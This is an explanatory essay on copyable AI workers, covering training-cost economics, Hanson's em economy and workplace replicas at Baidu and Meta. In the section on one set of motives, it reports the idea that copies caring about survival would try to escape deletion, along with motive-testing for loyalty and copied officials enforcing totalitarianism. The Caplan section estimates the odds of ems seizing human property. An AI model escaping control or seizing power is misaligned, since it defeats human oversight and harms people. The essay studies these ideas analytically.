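# Copyable expert AI workers and what they mean for control and labour

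## What makes an AI worker copyable

An AI worker is an AI system that carries out, with some independence, paid tasks that a trained person would otherwise do, such as answering a customer's complaint, writing a program or checking a contract. Some economists now treat such systems as a form of labour. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls them "synthetic labor" and points out that they do not tire, can be in many places at once, and take almost no time to replicate. A firm that wants a second excellent tax lawyer has to find or train another person, but if it has one excellent AI tax worker and enough computers, it can run a thousand copies the same afternoon.

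### One file, many workers

The core of an AI worker is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, training adjusts these weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In the first stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines it with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and takes a great deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

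Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. The developer stores them in a file that can be duplicated without loss. The weights do nothing until an operator loads them onto chips and feeds in a task. The chips then use the weights to calculate the model's words or actions. Both training and running a model require compute, meaning computing power and the money to pay for it. A copy is one running instance of the model. If ten customers write in at the same moment, they get ten copies, each with its own conversation and all using the same weights. One set of chips often runs many copies at once, so adding a worker doesn't always require duplicating the file.

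A model that only answers questions can do little of a worker's job. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers add: a lasting workspace with files, a browser and a command line, reusable procedures for recurring jobs, and checks on whether the job is really finished. An agent is a model with tools of this kind, set up to take actions over many steps, and each running agent is one copy at work. A group of copies has a director, the person or organisation that gives it goals and receives the results.

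Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital computers can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, which makes the model "immortal". In a machine that worked more like a brain, knowledge would belong to one piece of hardware and be lost when that hardware failed. A younger machine could learn only by imitating the older one, and Hinton wrote that "education is a slow and painful process". Human training has the same drawback, since a surgeon needs many years of study and supervised practice, and each person she trains needs about as many.

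All copies start with the same abilities and the same faults. If a model misreads a certain clause in insurance contracts, it will tend to misread that clause in every office that uses it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, cites earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that when institutions share one classification algorithm, their errors become perfectly correlated and they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. The errors of today's AI workers are less than perfectly correlated, because these workers usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. But all copies share the tendency towards a given error, so a director who has one copy check another gets less than a real second opinion. Buying the second opinion from a rival developer helps only up to a point, since *Correlated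 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, on three datasets, that the more accurate models make similar mistakes. Imas, Koh and Legg argue in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) that a well-mixed human team can outperform AI that is more capable than the average person, because people's faults differ from person to person.

### Spreading the cost of training

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the workforce matters so much. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train an AI accountant that stays useful for one year, and each copy costs $20,000 in compute to run for that year. A human accountant's education costs $200,000, or $10,000 a year over a twenty-year career, and the salary is $120,000 a year.

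| Number of workers | Training cost per AI worker | Running cost per AI worker | Total per AI worker | Total per human accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,020,000 | $130,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $130,000 |

With ten copies, the AI accountant costs about 77 times as much as a person. The two cost the same at a little over 900 copies, and at 100,000 the AI costs less than a sixth as much. The human figure in the table stays the same because each accountant has to be trained separately. In practice it would probably rise, since anyone trying to hire 100,000 accountants would soon be bidding against other employers. The yearly cost of an AI worker is F/N + v, where F is the training cost, N the number of copies and v the cost of running one. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. A million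 copies would bring the total down to $20,100, only slightly less than at 100,000 copies, and no number of copies brings it below $20,000.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, use the same sum to model when an organisation should hand a task to AI. They add two terms to the training share and the running cost: a cost that depends on how capable the system must be, and a penalty for the risk of unreliable output, broken rules and damage to reputation. An AI worker can therefore be the wrong choice even if it is cheaper on training and running costs alone. They also reject the common idea that an extra AI worker costs nothing.

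Real figures fit the formula loosely. The cost to be spread includes more than the training run that produces the finished model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generated data and basic research.

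The running cost varies even more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord used benchmark data to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replaced. The costs ranged from 40 cents to $350, against roughly $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and perhaps too high, and all these models are now out of date. Still, the pattern is a reason not to quote one price for "an AI worker", because the same model can be much cheaper than a person on short tasks and just as expensive on long ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), that once a firm has one top engineer in AI form, "the marginal copy costs pennies".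 That is true of duplicating the file, but running the copy on a hard task may cost much more.

### Two routes for human expertise

The skill in an AI worker comes largely from people, by two routes. The first is general training on books, web pages and published code produced by very many people, most of whom never knew they were contributing. This gives a model broad competence, but *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) notes that such a model usually lacks the specialised knowledge it would need inside a particular organisation. For example, a model trained on every tax textbook may still have no information about why one client always files late.

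The second route is to capture the documents and habits of one person or team. Employers already hold much of the raw material in call recordings, emails, review comments and screen recordings of staff filling in forms. A firm can retrain the model's weights on these records, or leave the weights alone and give every copy a skill file, which is a written package of instructions and examples. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) produces such a file from a colleague's chats and documents, without claiming to reproduce the person. Either way, the firm captures the expertise once and every copy can use it. In Cullen and colleagues' account, firms used to "rent" expertise, paying for it period by period for as long as the worker stayed, whereas captured expertise becomes capital that the firm owns.

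The trouble with the second route is tacit knowledge, the know-how that a skilled person uses but has never written down. An apprentice who follows a baker's recipe may still make a dense loaf, because the baker can't fully describe how the dough should feel on a damp morning. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we know more than we can tell", and the economist David Autor (2026) uses the phrase in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. An ordinary program needs rules that somebody can state, whereas a model that learns from examples can pick up some of what the baker can't put into words, but only if the examples contain it.

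A firm's written records often leave out some of what its workers know. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers, and in areas such as client interaction and project management, over 80% said they had expertise that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. The Shanghai company Kupas Technology tries to capture this expertise by interviewing experienced practitioners as well as collecting their records. In the company's own paper, *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), an agent given the resulting material scored 9.83 points higher than one that only searched the raw records.

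Interviews work only if people are willing to talk. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management complete a simulated task, such as handling a private complaint about a manager. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from what they had written, and each participant decided whether the organisation could keep it for others to use. Those told that the users would be AI systems agreed less often than those told they would be human professionals, and worried more about losing control and being replaced. The study was small and the workplace was imaginary. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered a larger trial, which is under way but has no results yet, at a consulting firm that is inviting around 5,000 employees to build AI agents trained on their own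 knowledge. Half are offered the prospect of recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave.

Tacit knowledge is an obstacle to making the first copy of an expert. Once that knowledge is in a model's weights or in a file, it can be copied as easily as anything else the model has learned.

### What a director still needs

The first requirement for copying an AI worker is compute. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The chips shipped through 2027 could run an estimated 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, but many firms will want a share of that limited capacity.

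The copies also need access. A thousand AI bank analysts are useless without the bank's ledgers, and somebody has to decide which of them may read the ledgers and which may move money. Somebody also has to check their work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee. A director who runs a thousand copies of such a worker has far more output to check, and copies with the same blind spots can take over only part of the checking. A copy also can't lose a professional licence or pay damages itself, so when it does harm, courts have to look for a person or company behind it to hold responsible.

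Extra copies of an AI worker are useful only if someone wants their output. A town that needs 200 wills a year doesn't need more because it has 100,000 lawyers instead of one. Cheaper work does create new demand, though. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) expects clients to commission tiny jobs that were never worth a person's time, and says total spending on labour might not fall. It also warns of monopoly, because one successful AI agent can take all the jobs at once, whereas a fully booked human expert has to turn clients away, which leaves work for her rivals.

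### Pay, loyalty and three questions

An expert's full diary is also part of why their work pays what it does. Suppose the only piano tuner on an island charges $100 a visit but would still do the job for $60. The extra $40 is a scarcity rent, the part of an expert's pay that exists because few people have the skill. If a second tuner moves in, the price falls towards $60, even though the first still tunes just as well. Imas and colleagues centre their argument on this effect. They argue that human expertise can earn scarcity rents because it is in fixed supply, and that copying expertise for the cost of compute removes those rents. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, are less sure how AI will change the value of expertise. It might dilute the value of what many people know and raise the value of what a few know, or it might let more people with suitable training and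 tools into law, health care and the skilled trades, and they expect some of both.

Another difficulty in hiring an expert is getting him to pursue your aims and not his own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where an "agent" is anyone who acts for someone else. For example, a mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes need replacing knows more about cars than she does, and he earns more if she agrees. In an essay that he gives a 25% chance of being roughly right, Patel supposes that a company of AI copies would have no such problem among its staff, since every copy would work for the company's profit. The company would have a worse problem with its shareholders, who would know next to nothing about what the copies were doing.

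The first half of that is doubtful. Identical copies may well agree with one another, but whether they agree with their director depends on how they were trained, and a flaw in that training would affect every copy.

The same three questions apply to a call centre, an actor's contract and an imagined company without employees. What do the copies do for their director that human staff could not do, or not at that price? Who controls the copies, and who is responsible for the damage when they go wrong? Who gains or loses income among the director, the owner of the weights, the people whose skill the copies reproduce, and the people who now compete with the copies for work?

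## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

Long before any AI model could do a lawyer's work, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what would happen to pay and organisations if someone could copy skilled people. He set out the core of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and extended it to a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016), the first detailed economic study of copyable experts.

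Hanson calls his workers "ems", short for brain emulations. The book's *Introduction* defines an em as a computer model made by scanning a particular human brain and recording its cells and their connections, so that the model processes signals in the same way. An em made from a contract lawyer would remember her childhood and could draft a lease on its first day. The scan would also carry over her tacit knowledge without anyone having to put it into words.

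Hanson assumes that engineers can make ems cheaply, copy them exactly and run them at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. The engineers don't understand how the brain works as a whole, so they can't redesign an em beyond a few tweaks. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that no other kind of AI has reached human level. He guesses that ordinary software will be less than halfway there when ems arrive, perhaps within a century. In a talk on the book, he said he based this estimate of software's progress on asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far the field had moved towards human abilities in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and at that rate going from the start to human level would take two to four centuries.

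### Why the wage falls to the cost of a copy

The 1994 paper uses the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer to work out how copying affects wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She is neutral about more people like herself existing, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If a contract lawyer's wage is more than the copy needs for that, she agrees. She may agree even if the copy has to buy its own computer with a loan and repay it from its wages.

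She reasons the same way about each later offer. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, until it reaches the lowest she would accept. Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to produce this result, provided they couldn't agree among themselves to keep the wage up.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the final wage has three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The first two are the running cost and training share from the AI accountant example, where they made up the employer's cost for one kind of worker. Here they set the pay of everyone in the trade, including humans.

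Suppose that 1,000 human contract lawyers earn $120,000 a year each, and that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. Running an em lawyer costs $12,000 a year, and the extra payoff is $3,000. Training costs $1 million, or less than $20 per copy across 64,000 copies. A copy therefore needs to earn about $15,000 a year.

| Contract lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Wage minus the $15,000 a copy needs |
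|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all human) | $120,000 | $105,000 |
| 4,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| 9,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| 16,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| 64,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

The first copies can earn far more than they need, so investors are keen to lend to them. By the time there are 9,000 lawyers, nine times as many as before, the wage has fallen to $40,000, and a human lawyer who can't live on less has to think about leaving. Ems don't need food, so the copying continues until the wage reaches $15,000, where the scarcity rent has disappeared. Total pay has then risen eightfold, from $120 million to $960 million, but $768 million of that goes to whoever rents out the computers.

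Hanson's own estimate is looser than this example. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems made from 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks.

The wage and the hardware cost can also meet at a higher level. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that more copies would bid up the price of computing. If the yearly cost of hardware rose from $12,000 to $37,000, copying would stop at 9,000 lawyers and a wage of $40,000. The human lawyer could then stay in work for as long as chips remained scarce.

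Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached the same result for a whole economy. While machines that can replace people cost too much to build, wages rise with output per head. Once such machines pay, investors build them until a machine worker's wage just covers the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

wage = P × (interest rate + yearly rate at which P falls)

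If P, the price of a machine worker, is $20,000, interest is 15% and prices halve every two years (a fall of about 35% a year), the wage is $10,000. Two years later, P is $10,000 and the wage is $5,000 for both people and machines. In Hanson's own numerical example, the economy doubles every 18 months, compared with every 16 years without such machines. Human wages can still rise if the owners of capital keep paying for things that only people can provide, such as the status of having a human servant.

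### Why a thousand people could supply most workers

In Hanson's economy, the best lawyer can be copied, so she is never fully booked and leaves no clients for the second-best. A lawyer who does 30% less work costs just as much to run. At the final wage she would earn $10,500, less than the $12,000 cost of her hardware, so nobody would lend money to make a copy of her.

Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, whom he compares with Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Investors would look for capable people who would also work for very little and value life even when it is hard, because their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. The first people scanned would also have an advantage, because their copies would gain experience and a reputation before rivals arrived. In 1994 Hanson thought that if scanning stayed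 expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes employers who narrow the selection further by training a few machine minds intensely and then making many copies of the very best. He expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together, too. But he accepts that a large family of copies may do badly in trades that depend on creativity, because its members think too much alike.

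### Copies for an hour, and clans that answer for them

At any given moment most ems are what Hanson calls spurs. A spur is a copy that an em splits off for one task, often about an hour long, and that then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Because a spur starts fresh and stops before it tires, Hanson reckons it cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the original em doesn't learn from the task. He expects ems to feel about a spur ending roughly as people feel about forgetting a party after drinking too much.

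Forgetting can protect privacy. A police spur could read someone's private files, report only whether it found a crime, and then end, so that nobody remembers the rest. The same arrangement would suit auditors and counsellors.

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and in his economy the clan is legally liable for what its members do. If an employer hires ten thousand copies of one lawyer and one of them steals, the employer can sue the clan. The theft costs the other copies money and damages the name they share, so the clan has good reason to police its members. In the 1994 paper, Hanson suggested fining every copy for the crimes of any one, with insurance to spread the cost. Lenders could refuse credit to a whole family of copies after one of them had deliberately defaulted.

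Hanson expects nepotism within clans to cause more trouble than family nepotism does today. For example, the lawyer, the judge and the expert witness in a case might all be copies of one person. He thinks ems would need strong rules against nepotism and would rely less on professional experts.

### Owners and everyone else

Hanson expects that all human workers will have to retire. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said people and ems wouldn't divide up work the way people and ordinary machines do. Existing machines are very unlike people, so there are many jobs that people do better and many that machines do better. An em is so much like a person that if it is better at any job, it is probably better at most of them.

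This retirement could be luxurious for people with capital. Suppose output doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model. A woman with $50,000 in a fund that grows at the same rate would have $800,000 after six years if she spent none of it. A neighbour who had a good salary but no savings would have nothing.

Hanson writes that total human wealth would rise fast even while the human share of all wealth fell. That is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help the neighbour. He advises people to move their assets away from wages well in advance and to make sure that everyone has either assets or insurance. In 1994 he also argued that politicians under pressure should tax ems and their copies and pay the proceeds to the losers, which he thought much better than a ban. He admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains, and that this tax would look odd because, counted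 per copy, it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

### One set of motives, copied many times

Hanson's ems cooperate because contracts and reputations give them an incentive to. Shulman expected copying to produce more unified groups of related ems, which he called superorganisms. Their members would be ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Hanson argues that an employer could get more work from an em by saving its state when it is sharpest, running a copy for each short job and deleting the copy afterwards. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Once wages have fallen to the cost of running an em, even a modest productivity gain would let the ems that accept deletion outbid the others for hardware and soon make up most of the population.

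Employers would secure loyalty by a similar method. They would give copies psychological tests, place them in staged situations and inspect their software until their motives were clear. They would then put further copies of the tested state to work and replace each one before experience could change its motives. Shulman wrote that a government could use this method to staff an ideologically uniform army, civil service and police force, with perhaps one such official for every other resident. It could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

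This gives enormous power to whoever shapes the original. A dictator today depends on thousands of officers, any of whom might refuse an order, but a dictator who could copy one tested saved state would only need to make sure that one mind was loyal. Shulman recommended carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest ems to make their characters benevolent, but somebody with worse intentions could follow the same steps. He also saw a peaceful use, in which rival countries inspect each other with joint teams of copies and reset them regularly so that they can't take secrets home.

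Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that groups which share values closely tend to be small, like a team or a firm, and that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Resetting a copy to its saved state also erases what it has learned since, such as a year's experience with shipping contracts, and there may be no easy way to merge the lessons of a thousand specialists into one mind. He thought property rights and contracts could deliver most of the same gains, since an em can agree before it exists that its life will end when it can no longer pay for it. He conceded that copies of one intensely trained em, doing similar work, would coordinate a bit better than strangers.

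The point about lost learning is persuasive for a law firm but less reassuring about a secret police, because a ruler might accept some inefficiency in exchange for officers who never change sides.

### Caplan on docile workers and rich humans

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist and a colleague of Hanson's, accepts much of the wage argument. In 2011 he wrote on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to near-complete agreement. By his account, both expected intelligent machines to vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people went on consuming far more than that.

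Caplan disagrees with Hanson about what the workers would be like. In a review on Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, humble workaholics who never complain. He also expected employers to treat the copies as slaves. In a rejoinder on Econlib, he argued that harsh threats were wasteful in the past because owners often didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would lose nine slaves in ten. In another Econlib post, he wrote that an employer of ems could test a few dozen copies under extreme pressure and punish any later copy that did worse.

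In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thought the right comparison was the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody expects to work better under torture. Caplan objected that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. He is right that studies of free workers can't show how well coercion works on people who can't leave, though one weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy.

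Hanson's second defence, repeated in *Caplan Debate Status*, was that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either consent because they expected decent treatment or die against their will. This protects them only until the scan is over. Afterwards, their copies depend on the law and on whoever holds the file. Hanson also had Caplan audit five random pages of the book, which Caplan judged 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same list, and half of that rested on the idea that ems would be very literally robot-like.

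Caplan thought Hanson was too gloomy about people's economic position and too optimistic that they would keep their property. He saw no sense in calling people "marginalized" when they owned most of the wealth, since nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars themselves. But ems would typically run about a thousand times faster than people, so many em generations would pass in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that people would keep their property, based on ems and people relying on the same courts and banks. Caplan didn't expect a revolt, because he thought employers would choose ems for their docility.

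The two also disagreed about Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month, which Caplan called his "single craziest claim". Caplan expected zoning, regulation and scarce resources to slow growth long before that. Hanson answered that farming and industry had each brought a huge jump in growth despite similar obstacles. The wage argument doesn't depend on monthly doubling, since copies could undercut human lawyers in an economy growing at 4% a year, but the luxurious retirement depends on fast growth. If bottlenecks hold back output while copying still drives down wages, $50,000 of savings won't grow to $800,000 in six years.

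### What holds without brain scans

Other readers doubted Hanson's starting point. In a 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor considered the book's most uncertain assumptions to be those that make human-level intelligence hard to understand. Hanson acknowledged that technology enthusiasts found ems slow and inefficient compared with the AI they expected, and his book briefly considers a variation in which AI software progresses faster. The doubters were right about the order of events, since AI workers trained on text and code already do paid tasks and nobody has yet run a human brain as software.

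The wage argument applies to AIs as well as uploads. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) described his growth model as one for "uploads or AIs". Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Deploying it at scale amounts to a massive increase in the labour supply, so wages fall unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate.

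An em can do everything its original could, while an AI worker may do most of a job and leave the rest to a person. Hanson compares automation to a rising sea. Machines take over the tasks under water, and the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. For example, a lawyer whose AI drafts every contract might earn more for negotiating them. Later economists have built formal models of firms that combine copies with scarce human skills.

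The other condition is competition. Hanson's thousand originals compete with each other, but a single company may own the weights of the only good AI lawyer. With the numbers in the table, that company would make the most money by running 16,000 copies and charging clients $30,000 for each, twice what a copy costs. Its profit would be $240 million a year, and it would have no reason to expand to 64,000 copies. Human lawyers would still be priced out.

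The idea of short-lived copies applies easily to AI because a developer can repeatedly start and stop copies of a model. Shulman's argument therefore no longer depends on workers who consent to deletion, but it still depends on workers whose motives have been well tested.

Hanson's social arrangements depend much more on the scans. Clans can take responsibility for their members because ems are people with savings and reputations, which an AI model's copies don't have. Ems are also copied from a small set of people, whereas a leading AI model draws on the work of very many people and doesn't reproduce any one of them. The consent that Hanson relied on in arguing against Caplan depends on scanning too. The lawyer has to be there in person for a brain scan, but a company that holds her emails and drafts can train a model on them without asking her.

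## Employees recorded and turned into software at Baidu and Meta

In 2026 employers in China and the United States began to turn their staff's expertise into software, using records of what they did on office computers. Some Chinese firms built replicas of individual employees from their chats, documents and code. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, recorded employees at their keyboards to teach its AI models how people work.

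### Two people who left replicas behind

An engineer at Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, spent his last week there helping to build an AI version of himself. Speaking under a pseudonym, he estimated that it covered 90% of his work.

That is his own estimate, and it is unclear what it measures. Suppose he had 90 routine tasks a month that took half an hour each and ten hard ones that took eight hours each. A replica that did only the routine tasks would cover 90% of his tasks but only 45 of his 125 hours, or 36%. Baidu would still need someone for the other 80 hours, and that person would have to understand the system about as well as he did.

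According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), a games company in Shandong province trained an AI system on the old chat logs, work documents and habits of a human resources (HR) specialist who quit, and did not hire a replacement. The replica answers routine HR questions, drafts meeting invitations and produces spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions. The specialist had agreed to the project and found it "kind of fun".

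Nobody seems to have compared either replica with an ordinary AI agent. Any current model can draft a meeting invitation, so the HR replica may not need the records of the woman it imitates for much of its work. Those records could add local knowledge, such as who approves leave in the art department in practice. To find out how much they help, the company would have to give one agent her records and another only the staff handbook, then ask both the same questions.

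### From chat logs to a skill file

A tool called colleague.skill made such replicas famous. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released it at the end of March 2026 with a slogan about turning "cold farewells into warm Skills". The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone presented it as satire, but according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Zhou wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory. Within days, nearly 15,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The software worked well enough for people to take it seriously.

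Suppose a firm wants a skill file for Mei, who reviews changes to its payment software. The firm first collects her records. City News Service lists the inputs to colleague.skill as chat logs and documents from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, emails, and screenshots from the messaging app WeChat. For an engineer, the firm would add her code and her comments on other people's code. Somebody then has to remove lunch plans, duplicates and passwords from the records.

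A language model searches the remaining material for patterns. It might find that Mei rejected 40 changes, 31 of them because a customer could pay twice if the network failed at the wrong moment. It then writes a rule based on these 31 cases, such as "Check that running this code twice charges the customer only once", and attaches two of her comments as examples. The tool also describes her manner, including how she avoids blame, and offers preset personalities such as "ByteDance style" and "old-school state enterprise".

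The finished skill file is mostly plain text, sometimes with small programs for the agent to run. It opens with a short description of when to use it. When a colleague asks for a review of a payment change, the agent matches the request to that description, reads the rest of the file and applies Mei's rules alongside what the model learned in training. If the agent makes a mistake, a colleague can open the file and correct a sentence, and every copy of the agent that loads the file afterwards will use the correction.

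Caixin calls the wider practice "skill distillation". According to a summary published with its story, which Caixin labels as AI-generated, in one stage firms train a model on the cleaned data. Training a model takes more records and compute than making a skill file, and the result is harder to inspect.

A skill file written for one company's model can also work with another's. The format comes from Agent Skills, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, and The World of Chinese reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs have since adopted it. By April 2026 one online marketplace listed more than 700,000 skill packages, according to City News Service. Most are not meant to imitate a colleague. In Caixin's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026), a software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle described a typical workplace use, in which the engineer's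 team had put its shared experience into skills for reviewing code.

The file still lacks Mei's tacit knowledge, such as her reasons for approving 600 changes without comment. The Baidu engineer could fill some of these gaps because he was still there to answer questions, but an employer who starts the process after the expert has left can't ask.

### Blurring the file

Within days of colleague.skill's success, a developer named Deng Xiaoxian built a tool to thwart it by letting workers withhold their knowledge unnoticed. In China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, Deng objects to taking people's jobs and then keeping them at work forever, without pay, as a skill file. Economists have modelled when workers withhold knowledge and what payment would persuade them to share it.

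Employees whose managers have asked for a skill file run the file through Deng's "anti-distillation" tool before handing it over. The tool replaces the useful parts with "correct but useless nonsense", in the wording of Global Neighbours' copy of the Caixin story. The company gets a file that looks complete, and the employee keeps a private backup.

Sixth Tone illustrated the effect with advice about database transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. When a customer moves $100 from savings to a current account, the bank puts both steps in one transaction so that the money can't leave one account without reaching the other. While the transaction is open, the database may lock the customer's records.

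Suppose an engineer's file includes a warning not to contact an outside service, such as one that sends text messages, while a transaction is open. If the service takes 30 seconds to reply, every other program that needs the records locked by the transaction waits 30 seconds too. A blurred version of the file might include only the advice to manage transactions carefully. That advice is correct, but an agent couldn't learn from it to send the text message outside the transaction.

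This may not protect the engineer much. The warning about outside services is common advice and probably appears many times in the published code used to train models. Blurring works better on facts that exist only inside the firm, such as the text service always slowing down on the last day of the month. Even then, the tool changes only the documents the employee hands over. If she complained about the text service in a Feishu chat two years ago, her employer probably still has the message.

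### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's method gave employees less chance to edit what was recorded. In April 2026 the company told staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which would use software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots, as Reuters reported in *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A Meta research scientist told colleagues that the company's models struggled with tasks such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that everyone could help "simply by doing their daily work".

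A model can write a program and still make mistakes using a menu, because the internet holds millions of finished programs and reports but few records of what their authors clicked along the way. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI unit, complained in 2024 that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere", as quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Other developers were also looking for workplace data. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from their previous jobs.

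Developers commonly use such recordings to train a model to predict what the person did next. For example, an employee filing an expense claim opens the form's "Category" menu, scrolls past "Meals" and picks "Rail travel". The developer gives the model a picture of the form and the purpose of the task, compares the model's next click with hers, and adjusts the model's weights to make her click more likely. After enough examples from enough people, the model should be able to use menus that were not in its training data. Meta has not said whether it used the MCI data this way.

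In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct them, review the results and help them improve. He wanted the agents to learn from the cases where employees had felt the need to step in.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, went further in a leaked recording of a company meeting. He said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He also assured staff that no human was watching them and that Meta wasn't using the data to track performance, according to Common Dreams (2026). Demonstrating how to use a drop-down menu doesn't require unusual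 intelligence, so Zuckerberg's argument makes sense only if Meta also hoped to learn how skilled staff tackle a whole task.

The software collected enough data for that larger purpose. By late May it was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites, and Meta had acknowledged that it would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* describes internal materials that also list browsing history, clipboard actions and code changes among the data MCI might capture. Meta's spokesman told Reuters in *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* that the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

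### A petition, a pause button and an exposure

When an employee asked at the launch how to opt out, Bosworth replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. Gmail was one of the approved sites, so he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on the laptop. That week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Staff could reasonably suspect that they were training their own replacements, though Meta has shown no agent trained on MCI data that has taken over anyone's job.

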